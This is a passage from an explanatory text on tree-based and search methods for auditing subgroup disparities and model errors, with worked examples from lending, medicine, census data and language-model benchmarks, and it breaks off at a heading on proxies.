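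In the bank's table, an auditor could name race as the protected attribute. The racial gap among all applicants is zero. After a split by sex, the gap is 20 percentage points among women and 20 points in the opposite direction among men, so the first split already reveals the disparity.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on a simulated version of a pricing scheme that journalists had reported at Staples, an American office-supply chain. The scheme gave online discounts to people who lived near a competitor's shop. The simulated customers came from US census data, and the protected attribute was income. Among 494,436 people, 6.1% of those with incomes under $50,000 and 5.7% of the others would have paid the higher price. Among the 23,532 white Californians, the figures were 7.8% and 4.4%. This gap barely shows in the national figures, and it arose even though the pricing rule did not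 use income.

FairTest can find the subgroups where a known attribute matters most, but the auditor has to choose which attribute to test. Von Zahn and colleagues add that an auditor can manipulate such tools by leaving out an inconvenient group.

### Automatic Location of Disparities

Von Zahn and colleagues designed Automatic Location of Disparities (ALD) for auditors who do not know in advance which attributes matter. It is a free package for R that needs only a file of people's characteristics and the decisions they received. It works in three steps:

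1. **Find candidate groups.** Divide the records at random into two halves, and grow 25 conditional inference trees on the first. Each tree uses a random 63.2% of that half. Each split can use only a random selection of the attributes, such as two out of three or six out of 30. A branch ends when none of the attributes on offer has a p-value below 0.1.
2. **Test them.** In the second half, compare the outcome rate in each leaf with the rate among everyone outside it, using a chi-squared test. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of leaves tested.
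3. **Write the report.** Rank the groups with significant disparities by p-value or by the size of the gap. List the top three, with each group's description, number of members, gap, test statistic and corrected p-value.

The randomness in the first step can help the trees find hidden combinations of traits. In one random sample of the bank's records, Black applicants might happen to have a slightly higher refusal rate than white applicants. If a tree splits by race for that reason, the large gaps between women and men appear at the next step. A misleading first split does little harm because the final measurements come from the second half of the records.

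Suppose one leaf consists of Black women. The second half of the bank's records contains 125 Black women, and the bank refused 38 of them (30.4%). It refused 62 of the 375 other applicants (16.5%). The chi-squared statistic is 11.3, with a p-value of about 0.0008 before correction. The gap is 14 percentage points, although Black women's true refusal rate is 20 points higher than that of Black men or white women. The measured gap is smaller because the comparison group also includes white men, whom the bank refused as often as Black women. An auditor should therefore also compare Black women with each neighbouring group separately.

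Von Zahn and colleagues recommend ranking by p-value, which tends to favour large groups, for companies that face legal risk if any disparity exists. Ranking by the size of the gap puts the most strongly affected groups first, though some of them may be small.

Von Zahn and colleagues tested ALD on simulated data with planted disparities. In the first test, each dataset had 10,000 people aged 18 to 90, and those in a band around age 54 had a higher outcome rate. A method succeeded if it found the edges of the band to within 5% of the age range and left irrelevant variables out of the description. ALD generally succeeded more often than two earlier methods, one of which found the band in fewer than 15% of runs.

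The second test used the same crossed pattern as the bank's table. In one version, two of the four combinations of race and gender had an outcome rate of 30% and the other two had 70%. ALD found the pattern much more often than the earlier methods, although its success rate could drop when the planted gap was very small. Versions of ALD that used a single CART tree, a single conditional inference tree or an ordinary random forest did not succeed. ALD seems to have succeeded because it combined many randomised trees with a statistical test at each split.

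These results probably make ALD look somewhat better than it is. Von Zahn and colleagues chose 25 trees partly because that number worked well in their experiments, and they had to adapt both earlier methods to a task they were not designed for. The simulated data also had only three characteristics, so a tree was quite likely to split on race or gender early by chance.

The search is harder with 30 characteristics, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose only the combination of race and sex matters, and the first split is equally likely to use any characteristic. It then has a 2 in 30 chance of using race or sex. Each of the two resulting groups has a 6 in 30 chance of being able to split on the other attribute, so the chance that at least one can is 36%. One tree therefore has about a 2.4% chance of finding the pattern in its first two levels, and 25 independent trees have a 45% chance. The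 pattern may also appear at deeper levels, but an auditor with many variables should probably grow more trees.

They also applied ALD to the Adult Income dataset, which comes from US census records. The outcome was an income above $50,000 a year, and the trees could split on age, sex, race, marital status and relationship to others in the household. These were the top three groups:

| Description of the group | People | Gap from everyone else |
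|---|---|---|
| Husbands recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, Black or white | 9,741 | 23.4 points |
| Men married to a civilian or a member of the armed forces, in the same race categories | 9,842 | 23.3 points |
| Men recorded as a husband or wife | 9,878 | 23.2 points |

The three descriptions cover almost the same people, so the report contains only one finding, that married men were much more likely to have high incomes. The first description does not mention sex or marital status because "husband" is a proxy for both. Someone who checked the report only for the words "male" and "female" would miss that the top group consists of men.

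The gap also combines two comparisons, because "everyone else" includes both married women and unmarried men. To separate them, an auditor would compare married men with each group. Von Zahn and colleagues describe ALD as a tool for generating hypotheses, which experts in the field, in law and in ethics then need to examine.

### Trees in population studies

Health researchers use similar trees to find groups with different rates of illness. Jin and Melaram (2025), in *Investigating Asthma Disparities in Hispanic Communities Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, studied 21,069 Hispanic participants in All of Us, a large American health research programme. Of these, 2,011 (9.5%) had an asthma diagnosis in their medical records. The researchers grew a conditional inference tree with up to six levels. It could only split groups of at least 100 people, and each leaf had to contain at least 50.

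The tree first split people at a body mass index of 34.9. Among people at or below this value, it put all 5,065 men in one leaf, where about 6% had asthma. One of the highest rates, about 20%, was in a leaf of 1,589 women with a higher body mass index, more education and limited income. Grouping people by a single characteristic gave a much narrower range of rates. For example, 10.6% of all women and 7.0% of all men had asthma.

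The rates come from the same records that produced the tree, so they are probably a little too extreme. But a leaf of 1,589 people has a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points, and this exaggeration is unlikely to explain a difference between 6% and 20%. A bigger concern is that the rates measure recorded asthma, which may differ from actual asthma. People who had not finished high school had the lowest recorded rate of any education group, 7.7%. Jin and Melaram suggest that more educated people may be more likely to seek care and receive a diagnosis. A leaf may therefore have a high rate because its members are more likely to have asthma, because doctors are more likely to record their asthma, or both.

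A much smaller study shows how quickly a tree's groups can become too small to split further. *Identifying Intersecting Factors Associated With Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Stanton, Trichtinger and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey of 274 transgender and gender-diverse American adults, of whom 80.3% had ever had suicidal thoughts and 36.1% had attempted suicide. The researchers first grew trees using characteristics that medical records usually contain, such as age, race and sexual orientation.

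For suicidal thoughts, the tree first separated people aged 39 or under from older people, then divided the younger group by race. It next split white, Latino and multiracial participants by sexual orientation, and Black participants and those of other races by age, at 26. The survey included only 37 people who were Black or in the "other" category, so at least one of the two leaves from the age-26 split must have had 18 people or fewer. A rate of 80% in a leaf that small would have a margin of error of at least 18 percentage points.

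The tree for suicidal thoughts predicted the right answer, out of "no", "once" and "more than once", for 60.4% of people. Always guessing "more than once" would have been right for about 65%. The tree is therefore not useful for predicting individual answers, but its leaves may still have different rates, because accuracy is a poor measure of differences in rates.

The first tree for suicide attempts had no splits, but with so few people, this does not show that all groups had the same rate. When the researchers added psychological and social measures, the tree split on everyday experiences of discrimination. Those experiences were from the previous year, but the attempts could have happened at any age, so the split describes a pattern in the survey and does not provide a way to identify risk in advance. Stanton and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and recommend repeating it in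 larger studies that follow people over time.

Economists also use trees to study *inequality of opportunity*, meaning how much of the inequality in an outcome comes from circumstances that people cannot control. *Health opportunity inequality in middle-aged and older adult cardiovascular and cerebrovascular patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 45,470 hospital patients in one Chinese province. The outcome was a health score based on whether doctors recorded the patient at discharge as cured, improved, not cured or dead.

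The method replaces each patient's actual health score with the average for patients in similar circumstances. Any inequality that remains must come from differences between those averages. The researchers then calculate:

```
Share due to circumstances = inequality of predicted health / inequality of actual health
```

They measured inequality by the mean log deviation, which is zero when everyone has the same score and rises as scores spread out. The estimated share was 11.5% with a conditional inference tree, 7.2% with a linear regression and 12.6% with a random forest. The tree predicted health better than the regression on test data, so its higher estimate probably reflects combinations of circumstances that the regression could not represent.

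The result depends heavily on which variables count as circumstances. The complexity of the patient's surgery accounted for 46% of the tree's estimate. Hu and colleagues treat complexity as a sign of access to advanced hospitals, but it may also reflect how ill patients were and what treatment they needed. The study uses the tree only to calculate an overall share, so it doesn't identify groups with good or poor health. Policymakers would need the description and average score of each leaf to find those groups.

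### Overlapping groups and guaranteed searches

A tree can break up an important group because its leaves do not overlap. If a tree first splits applicants by region, women over 60 end up in different branches. Each branch may contain too few of them to justify another split, even if the bank refuses them more often in every region.

Other methods search directly for descriptions and allow the groups to overlap. There are usually too many descriptions to check them all, so Divisi, the search tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, chooses 100 records at random and considers only descriptions that fit at least one of them. However large the dataset, a group that contains 5% of the population has a 99% chance of including at least one chosen record, and a group that contains 1% has a 63% chance.

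For each chosen record, Divisi scores every description with one condition, keeps the best 50, adds a second condition to each, and repeats the process for a third. If there are 50 or fewer characteristics, it keeps all the one-condition descriptions. Divisi would therefore find Black women in the bank's table, even though neither "Black" nor "woman" scores well alone. With hundreds of characteristics, it might discard both in the first round.

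One of its scores helps find such combinations by dividing a group's outcome rate by the highest rate among groups defined by only some of the same conditions. For Black women, the score is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. A score near 1 would mean that one of the conditions adds little and the auditor can drop it.

In tests against two exhaustive searches, Divisi found more of their top groups when it sampled more records or looked for larger groups. On a dataset of 200,000 reviews with 2,000 characteristics, it was up to 100 times faster than the exhaustive method that could handle the data. A disadvantage of overlapping groups is that they can contain many of the same people, as with the husbands and married men in the income data. Divisi shows the overlap on a map so an analyst can choose groups that cover different people.

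Neither a greedy tree nor a search of sampled records guarantees that the group it finds is the worst one. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst group is computationally hard in general. Their software, GerryFair, uses a faster approximate search. It defines a group by giving each characteristic a weight and including everyone whose weighted total exceeds a threshold.

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method that can prove its answer is the best. The method gives each possible condition, such as "female" or "over 60", a variable that equals 1 if the group's description includes it and 0 if not. An optimisation program then searches for the combination that scores highest on Kearns and colleagues' measure. Like the algorithms for optimal trees, the program can rule out many combinations without checking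 each one.

They also prove that this search is equivalent to finding the group whose share among refused applicants differs most from its share among accepted ones. In the bank's table, Black women make up 37.5% of refused applicants and 21.9% of accepted ones, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. Dividing their score of 0.025 by the product of the overall refusal and acceptance rates, 0.2 × 0.8, gives the same figure. Since this product is the same for every group, the same group always ranks first on both measures. The auditor can therefore search for the description that best separates refused applicants from accepted ones, a task for which many algorithms already exist.

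Němeček and colleagues tested the method on five sets of Californian census data, with between 1,229 and about 56 million possible groups. On samples of 50,000 people, it found the worst group in each dataset and proved that no other combination of conditions scored higher. For the weighted groups that GerryFair uses, it reached its 10,000-second time limit without a proof, but it still found groups with notably higher scores than GerryFair did. An auditor who relied on GerryFair could therefore pass a model that exceeds the limit on unfairness.

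The proof covers only the characteristics in the file and the categories into which the auditor divided numerical variables such as age. It also applies only to the records searched. When Němeček and colleagues trained models to keep a similar score for false positives below a limit, the models met the limit almost exactly on the training records. On new records, the worst group's score was slightly above it, but usually less than 1.5 times the limit.

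## Finding groups for which a model makes more errors

A decision tree can also divide people by how often a model is wrong about them. The auditor uses the model's error as the outcome and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. Suppose a bank's risk model was wrong about 150 of 1,000 borrowers: 80 of the 800 salaried borrowers (10%) and 70 of the 200 self-employed ones (35%). Splitting by type of work has a gain of 160 × 0.25², or 10, by the same formula as for refusals.

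*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2025) describes a general version. The method calculates each person's *loss*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For example, if the model gave a 30% risk of default to someone who defaulted, the squared loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The method then runs ordinary CART software on these losses.

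A group can have a high error rate because its outcomes are hard to predict or because the model is wrong about it. If half of a group will default and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the rest, even the best possible model will be wrong about half of the group. If only 5% will default, a model that always predicts repayment will be wrong 5% of the time. A tree grown on errors may therefore pick out groups with outcome rates near 50% even when no better model is possible. Comparing each group's average predicted risk with its actual outcome rate avoids this problem, because the best possible model would show no difference between the two in either group.

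Some measures of performance can be calculated only for groups, such as the *AUC*, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random person with the outcome than for a random person without it. To find groups where such a measure differs, Zhang and colleagues calculate it on both sides of each possible split and choose the split with the largest difference relative to its standard error. They applied this method to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years, using data from 48,909 participants in a screening trial. Across 1,000 runs with different random seeds, 70% of the trees had no splits, which they interpret as a sign that the AUC varied little between groups. But in simulations with 1,000 people and four groups with different errors, the same algorithm found exactly the right groups only about 3% of the time, so it may have missed real differences in the lung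 cancer model's performance.

### Comparing two models

A bank or court considering a new model needs to know how its errors would differ from those of the current method. In *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017) used a tree to compare COMPAS, a commercial risk score, with a simple rule based on the number of prior offences. Both predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The comparison used records published by ProPublica journalists on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida.

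| Measure | Prior offences | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64% | 66% |
| Defendants flagged as high-risk | 42% | 39% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 62% | 65% |
| Reoffenders whom the method flagged | 56% | 55% |
| Non-reoffenders whom the method flagged | 29% | 25% |

The two methods disagreed on 32% of defendants, nearly 2,000 people, even though they look almost interchangeable. About 17.5% of defendants were flagged only by the prior-offence rule, and about 14.5% only by COMPAS.

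The last row of the table is the *false-positive rate*. Chouldechova and G'Sell wanted to find groups in which the racial gap in this rate differed most between the methods. For any two groups of people, A and B, and any two models, they define:

```
Gap = false-positive rate for B − false-positive rate for A
Δ   = gap under model 2 − gap under model 1
```

Suppose model 1 wrongly flags 20% of A and 30% of B, and model 2 wrongly flags 30% of A and 20% of B. The gaps (B minus A) are +10 and −10 percentage points, so Δ, the second gap minus the first, is −20. Comparing only the sizes of the gaps would give zero and hide that the higher error rate moved from B to A. People whom both models flag, or neither flags, contribute equally to both gaps and cancel out. Δ therefore depends only on how often the models disagree, and in which direction.

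At each step, the algorithm tests whether Δ varies across the values of each characteristic, then splits on the characteristic with the smallest p-value. Final pruning removes splits that are statistically significant but too small to matter. The algorithm needs each model's classifications but not its inputs, so an auditor can use it on a commercial model whose workings are secret.

The COMPAS tree had seven leaves, defined by sex, age and the seriousness of the charge. Among young men, the racial gap in false-positive rates was large for COMPAS and almost zero for predictions based on prior offences. Reoffending rates differed between the seven groups, which partly explains why their false-positive rates differed. This cannot explain why the two methods differed within the same group, since both were applied to the same people.

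A second example shows why an auditor should look at the rates behind Δ. Chouldechova and G'Sell used census records to imitate a lending decision, and compared a small model with one that also used race and marital status. Among unmarried people with at least a college education, the larger model had a much narrower gap between men's and women's approval rates, largely because it approved far fewer of the men.

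*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) also looks for groups on which models disagree, here among hospital patients. Its strongest well-powered result was for patients with cardiac diagnoses. It recommends further checks on such groups, because disagreement alone does not show that either model is biased or unsafe.

### SliceFinder and SliceLine

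Software developers often call a group with shared characteristics a *slice*. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced SliceFinder, which finds large slices with high loss and short descriptions. A slice's average loss must be significantly higher than the rest of the data's, and the *effect size* must exceed a limit that the user sets. The effect size is the difference in average loss divided by the typical spread of individual losses. For a model that predicted income from census records, the average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28.

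SliceFinder can either grow a CART tree or check combinations of conditions level by level, starting with single conditions. Because a tree's leaves never overlap, the tree can find at most one of two problem slices that share members. In simulated data with planted errors, the level-by-level search located the affected records more accurately than the tree.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, presented a faster search that is certain to find the highest-scoring slices. It can discard many combinations without checking them because adding a condition never increases a slice's size or its total error. The score is:

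```
Score = α × (slice's average error / overall average error − 1)
        − (1 − α) × (total records / records in slice − 1)
```

The user chooses α, the weight on error as opposed to size, and SliceLine reports only slices with scores above zero. If α is 0.6, a slice containing half of the records is reported only if its average error is more than 1.67 times the overall average, so it must account for over 83% of all the error. If α is 0.9, the threshold for the same slice is 1.11 times the overall average. Sagadeeva and Boehm do not build in a significance test. They expect minimum slice sizes and manual inspection to make false discoveries unlikely.

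### FairTree

SliceLine and SliceFinder's level-by-level search both need numerical variables in bands, such as ages 20 to 29. Debelak designed FairTree to avoid this by testing all cut-points on a variable at once. The main version works like this for age:

1. Subtract each person's actual outcome from the model's prediction, so that a positive error means the prediction was too high.
2. Subtract the average error from every error.
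3. Sort people from youngest to oldest and keep a running total of their errors.
4. Divide the running total by the standard deviation of the errors times the square root of the number of people.
5. Find the point where the result is farthest from zero. If the distance exceeds 1.358, errors vary with age at the 5% significance level, and this point is the cut.

The running total always ends at zero. If errors are unrelated to age, it also tends to stay near zero throughout. Suppose a model's predictions for 400 loan applicants are 10 percentage points too high for the younger half and 10 points too low for the older half. The total climbs by 0.1 per person on average, reaches about 20 after 200 people, and then falls back. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the test statistic is about 20 / (0.4 × √400), or 2.5. With only 100 applicants, the same errors would give about 1.25,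 just short of significance.

A single test covers every cut-point, so age is not more likely to be chosen just because it has many values. For a variable with several unordered categories, FairTree uses half of the records to sort the categories by average error and the other half for the test. FairTree then corrects the p-values for the number of variables, splits on the variable with the smallest p-value, and repeats the process in each new group.

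#### Bias and variance

An automated essay scorer might always mark non-native speakers one point too low, or it might mark some of them too low and others too high, so that the errors average out. Debelak calls the first problem *bias* and the second *variance*. The steps above test for bias. To test for variance, FairTree keeps a running total of squared errors. If it has already found a difference in average error, it first subtracts each side's average from the errors on that side, since the difference would otherwise inflate the squares.

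Whether a group's errors come from bias or high variance affects the remedy. Bias may require changes to how the developer trains the model, while high variance in one group often suggests that the developer needs more or better data about that group.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance of the errors can differ between groups even when the model predicts every risk correctly. If everyone in a group has a 10% risk and the model predicts exactly 10%, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If everyone has a 40% risk and the model predicts exactly 40%, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. An auditor should check the groups' outcome rates before concluding that the model is less reliable for one of them.

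#### Tests against SliceLine

Debelak simulated essays with true scores from 1 to 4 and predictions whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. Each writer had five yes-or-no characteristics. One of them divided the writers into equal groups, and the simulation shifted the average error in one group. Debelak also tested a second version of FairTree, which compares squared errors and judges significance by shuffling. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulated datasets in which each method flagged any characteristic:

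| Essays | Shift in average error | FairTree, running total | FairTree, shuffling | SliceLine, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 11% | 6% | 95% |
| 500 | None | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 94% | 9% | 34% |
| 1,000 | None | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 17% | 14% |

In the rows without a shift, any flagged group is a false positive. Both versions of FairTree kept the false positive rate at or below about 5%. With α at 0.9, SliceLine flagged something in nearly every small dataset, because chance alone often gives one group an error well above average. With α at 0.6, which Debelak treats as the default, it flagged nothing in any of the 24 combinations of sample size and shift, because a group containing half of the essays would have had to account for 83% of the error to be flagged.

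The comparison is weaker evidence about trees than it seems. SliceLine and the shuffling version both use squared errors, which do not show whether a prediction was too high or too low. Before rounding, a shift of 0.2 raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29. These two methods performed about equally well with 1,000 essays, so much of the running-total version's advantage probably comes from keeping the direction of each error.

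The running-total version found the problem less often when the affected group was small. With 500 essays and a shift of 0.25, it found the problem 91% of the time when 100 writers were affected but only 32% when 50 were. It distinguished bias from variance fairly well, giving the right label in 89% of datasets with only bias and 83% of those with only variance.

In nearly every dataset, the method also found a penalty that applied only to boys who wrote on one of two topics. This penalty is easier to find than the crossed pattern of refusals by race and sex, because it also changes the average error for all boys and for everyone who wrote on that topic. The method was less accurate when two characteristics were correlated and only one affected the errors.

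#### The census illustration

Debelak then trained a random forest on the Adult Income data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and deliberately distorted some of its predictions by adding 0.35 for people under 25 and random noise for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. As a control, Debelak included a shuffled copy of age, which should be unrelated to the errors.

Both versions detected age and working hours and did not flag the control. They also flagged education, where Debelak had planted nothing. The shuffling version correctly labelled age as bias and hours as variance, while the running-total version labelled both as a mixture. Debelak's explanation is that with about 9,000 records, even minor differences become significant. The running-total version took 0.02 seconds and the shuffling version took 26 seconds.

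When Debelak grouped ages into decades, FairTree split at 35 instead of 25 because one age band mixed affected and unaffected people. SliceLine missed both planted errors in the grouped data and reported men instead. This illustration ranked the variables across the whole test set and did not repeat the tests inside each new group, so it provides little evidence of how well FairTree finds combinations in real data.

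### The unfairness tree

Neher and Wolfson designed another error tree for models that predict medical risks, which they call the unfairness tree. Their paper, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, builds on the conditional inference tree but replaces its usual test with a comparison of predicted and actual events. Take a model that predicts deaths among 1,000 patients:

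| Age | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 500 | 35 | 20 |
| 60 or over | 500 | 65 | 80 |

The model correctly predicted a total of 100 deaths, but patients under 60 account for 35% of the predicted deaths and only 20% of the actual ones, a difference of 15 percentage points. The algorithm calculates this difference for every possible age cutoff and keeps the largest.

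The method computes a p-value for each variable using a permutation test with 500 shuffles that keep each prediction paired with its outcome. It then splits on the variable with the strongest evidence, at the point where the difference is largest.

The test looks for *relative* errors, whereas FairTree's test for bias looks for absolute ones. The two can therefore disagree about the same model. Suppose low-risk patients have a true risk of 5% and high-risk patients 50%, and there are plenty of records:

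| Model | Predicted risks | FairTree's bias test | Unfairness tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points to every risk | 10% and 55% | No split | Splits |
| Multiplies every risk by 1.1 | 5.5% and 55% | Splits | No split |

A model that adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk doubles a 5% risk but raises a 50% risk by only a tenth, so its relative error varies. A model that multiplies every risk by 1.1 has the same relative error for everyone, but its absolute error is ten times as large for patients with a 50% risk as for those with a 5% risk. Both models overstate everyone's risk, so an auditor should also compare the average prediction with the overall outcome rate.

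In simulations with 1,000 people and no differences in performance, the tree made at least one split in 4.8% of datasets, close to the intended 5%. With the largest simulated calibration errors, it split in 94% of datasets and used at least one of the right variables in 92%. It found the right combination of variables in only 29% of datasets, even though the error for people with both characteristics was equivalent to predicting a 29% risk for someone whose true risk was 20%. The tree is therefore better at detecting that a variable is related to the model's errors than at identifying exactly which group is affected.

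### Outcomes altered by treatment

An accurate medical model can look inaccurate because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30 of 100 patients will die without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and only 15 die. The model seems to overstate the risk by 15 percentage points. If doctors treat patients in one group more often than similar patients in another, a tree fitted to the model's errors may separate the two groups, even though the model was right about the risk without treatment in both.

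Neher and Wolfson therefore replace each patient's actual outcome with an estimate of what would have happened without the treatment, or under whatever alternative the auditor uses for comparison. They combine two models. One predicts the outcome for untreated patients from their characteristics, and the other is a propensity score, the probability of receiving treatment. A standard way to combine them is:

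```
Treated patients:   estimate = predicted untreated risk
Untreated patients: estimate = predicted untreated risk
                      + (actual outcome − predicted untreated risk)
                        / probability of being untreated
```

In a hypothetical group of 400 similar patients, each has a 75% chance of treatment. Doctors treat 300 of them and leave 100 untreated, of whom 30 die. The true risk of death without treatment is 30%, but the outcome model predicts 20%. The estimate of this risk is 0.2 for each treated patient, 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.4 for each untreated patient who died, and 0.2 − 0.2 / 0.25 = −0.6 for each untreated survivor. The last two values are impossible as individual risks, but the average over all 400 patients is (60 + 102 − 42) / 400, or 30%, which matches the true risk.

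Statisticians call this method *doubly robust* because it works in large samples if either of the two models is right. It still requires some untreated patients of every kind and records of everything that affected both treatment and outcome. If doctors chose patients by how ill they looked and nobody wrote that down, the correction can fail.

### Different error measures find different groups

Calibration compares predicted risks with actual outcome rates. Two other common measures depend on a threshold above which the model flags a patient as high-risk. The *true-positive rate* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

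These measures can rank groups differently even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose risk of death is above 25%. Among 1,000 younger patients, 900 have a 5% risk and 100 have a 30% risk. Among 1,000 older patients, 500 have a 10% risk and 500 have a 50% risk.

| Measure | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths / actual deaths | 75 / 75 | 300 / 300 |
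| True-positive rate | 30 of 75 (40%) | 250 of 300 (83%) |
| Precision | 30 of 100 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| False-positive rate | 70 of 925 (8%) | 250 of 700 (36%) |

Splitting by age would not help a tree grown on calibration, but it would help one grown on any of the other three measures. The model misses most of the younger patients who die, which may matter a great deal to the hospital. But the developer could not fix this by correcting the predicted risks, because those risks are already right.

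Neher and Wolfson found that the choice of measure also matters in real data. They used data from GUSTO-I, a 1990 to 1993 trial of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, and analyzed 30,510 patients who had received either streptokinase or tissue plasminogen activator. They fitted six models of death within 30 days to 20% of the records, grew trees on 60%, and checked the leaves on the remaining 20%. The simplest model used only age and Killip class, a grade of heart failure, and the others included a random forest with 17 predictors. Overall the models performed similarly, with AUCs between about 0.78 and 0.82.

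Because the trial assigned the drugs at random, the correction for treatment was better justified than it would be with ordinary hospital records. The correction estimated each patient's outcome on streptokinase rather than with no treatment.

Age, sex, systolic blood pressure and Killip class appeared in trees for all three measures. The other variables differed:

| Measure | Other variables in the trees |
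|---|---|
| Calibration | Enrolment in the United States, time until chest pain eased, location of the heart damage, earlier cardiovascular disease |
| True-positive rate | Few |
| Precision | Height, earlier heart attack, further grades of heart failure, though less consistently across models |

The calibration tree for one of the more detailed models showed that the model underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States whose chest pain had taken more than an hour to ease and who had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It also showed that the model overestimated risk for 5,993 American patients. Most leaves in the calibration trees took three or more variables to describe. The errors in the leaves correlated strongly with those in the held-out records, especially among leaves with at least 50 patients.

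Neher and Wolfson argue that whether these differences are unfair depends on how doctors use the model, whom it affects, how large the differences are and wider ethical considerations. Many fairness criteria are also mathematically incompatible, so a model that meets one will often fail another. An auditor should choose the error measure before growing the tree, based on which mistakes would do the most harm.

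### Developers' tools and language models

Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a dashboard with an error tree, a decision tree that shows groups whose error rates are higher than the overall rate. Microsoft's *Use the responsible AI text dashboard (preview)* describes a version for text models, still in preview, that lets users choose which performance metric to display. Their choice does not affect how the software generates the tree, so someone who switches from error rate to another metric sees new figures for the same groups, which may not be the groups for which the new metric is worst.

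Before a tree can be used on images or text, each item needs labels for the characteristics the tree will split on. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) audited models that classify gender from photographs of faces. They labelled the photographs by race, age and features such as lighting and image quality, then compared combinations of these labels directly instead of growing a tree. Accuracy in the worst group was up to 26 percentage points below overall accuracy.

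Researchers who study language models have mostly looked for error groups without using decision trees. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested methods that use one language model to describe what another model's wrong answers have in common, and methods that first cluster similar questions. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an annotator check selected mistakes in detecting toxic comments. For several groups, they achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available group labels. These methods can find patterns that nobody has recorded as a variable, but their groups may be harder to define precisely than the leaves of a tree.

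Groups for which a language model seems to make more errors can be as misleading as subgroups found in any other search. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, on questions with recorded properties such as length and the number of steps needed. They selected properties in one part of the data and checked them in another. In an experiment with 160 questions about linked tables, the model was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest, and this pattern held up in the second part of the data.

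The results were different on two public benchmarks, where SliceLine found groups with high error rates, including one in LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% for all 115 questions in the sample. Repantis and colleagues tested single properties instead of SliceLine's combinations and confirmed none of them. In one analysis, the gap for one property fell from 36 percentage points in the first part of the data to 5 in the second. But they had too few questions to rule out real differences. In simulations that matched the LongBench sample, the true gap had to reach 46 or 47 points for their procedure to have about an 80% chance of confirming a pattern.

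## Why a split does not identify a cause

A variable causes an outcome if changing the variable would change the outcome. CART only compares people who already differ on the variable, and those people usually differ in other ways too. For example, a split on housing shows that a bank refused renters and owners at different rates, but not whether buying a home would have changed the bank's decision about a renter.

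Teng, Ahn and Lin (2023), in *VISPUR*, interviewed a social worker, a trading analyst and a designer of educational software. The three interviewees acknowledged that association does not necessarily imply causation, but they still used causal explanations to make sense of their results. The designer had found that students who engaged more with the software did worse in skill tests. The software may have been bad for them, or struggling students may have used it more.

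### Confounders

Teng and colleagues use data on an American job-training programme as their main example. Participants earned more than non-participants among Black people and among everyone else, but they earned less when the two groups were combined. The combined result could be mistaken for a reason to close the programme. The likely explanation is that Black people faced greater disadvantages, which lowered their earnings and gave them more reason to join. Ethnicity was a confounder because it was related to both participation and earnings.

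An invented bank whose applicants can take a budgeting course shows how the reversal works:

| Applicants | Took the course | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts | 120 of 300 refused (40%) | 50 of 100 refused (50%) |
| Light debts | 5 of 100 refused (5%) | 50 of 500 refused (10%) |
| Both | 125 of 400 refused (31%) | 100 of 600 refused (17%) |

If the bank did not record debts, a tree would split on whether people had taken a budgeting course, and a reader might conclude that the course harms their chances of approval. If the bank recorded debts, CART would split on debt first, and course-takers would have a lower refusal rate than others in both branches. Even that comparison could mislead, since people who finish a budgeting course may be careful with money in ways the bank never recorded.

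Debelak tested FairTree, the tree method for finding groups with different model errors, on a similar problem. In simulated sets of 600 essays, 70% of boys wrote on one topic and 70% of girls on another. The scoring model gave essays on one topic 0.3 points less, whoever wrote them. FairTree's running-total test flagged something in every dataset but identified topic in only 66%. The weaker shuffling test flagged something in 55% of datasets and identified topic in 48%. The running-total test was therefore wrong in 34% of datasets, compared with 7% for the shuffling test.

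One likely reason is that FairTree tests gender on all the essays but topic, which has three unordered categories, on only half of them.

The gap between boys and girls in such data is real. Suppose 70% of boys and 15% of girls wrote on the penalised topic. On average, the model would score boys 0.21 points too low and girls 0.045 points too low, even though it scored boys' and girls' essays on the same topic in the same way. Comparing boys and girls within each topic would show that the gap came from the topic, but only if someone had recorded it.

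Debelak calls this scenario confounding. But if gender influenced which topic pupils chose, topic would be a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. If teachers assigned the topics and classes with more boys happened to get the penalised one, the class would be the confounder. All of these scenarios could produce the same table of errors.

### Proxies and missing variables

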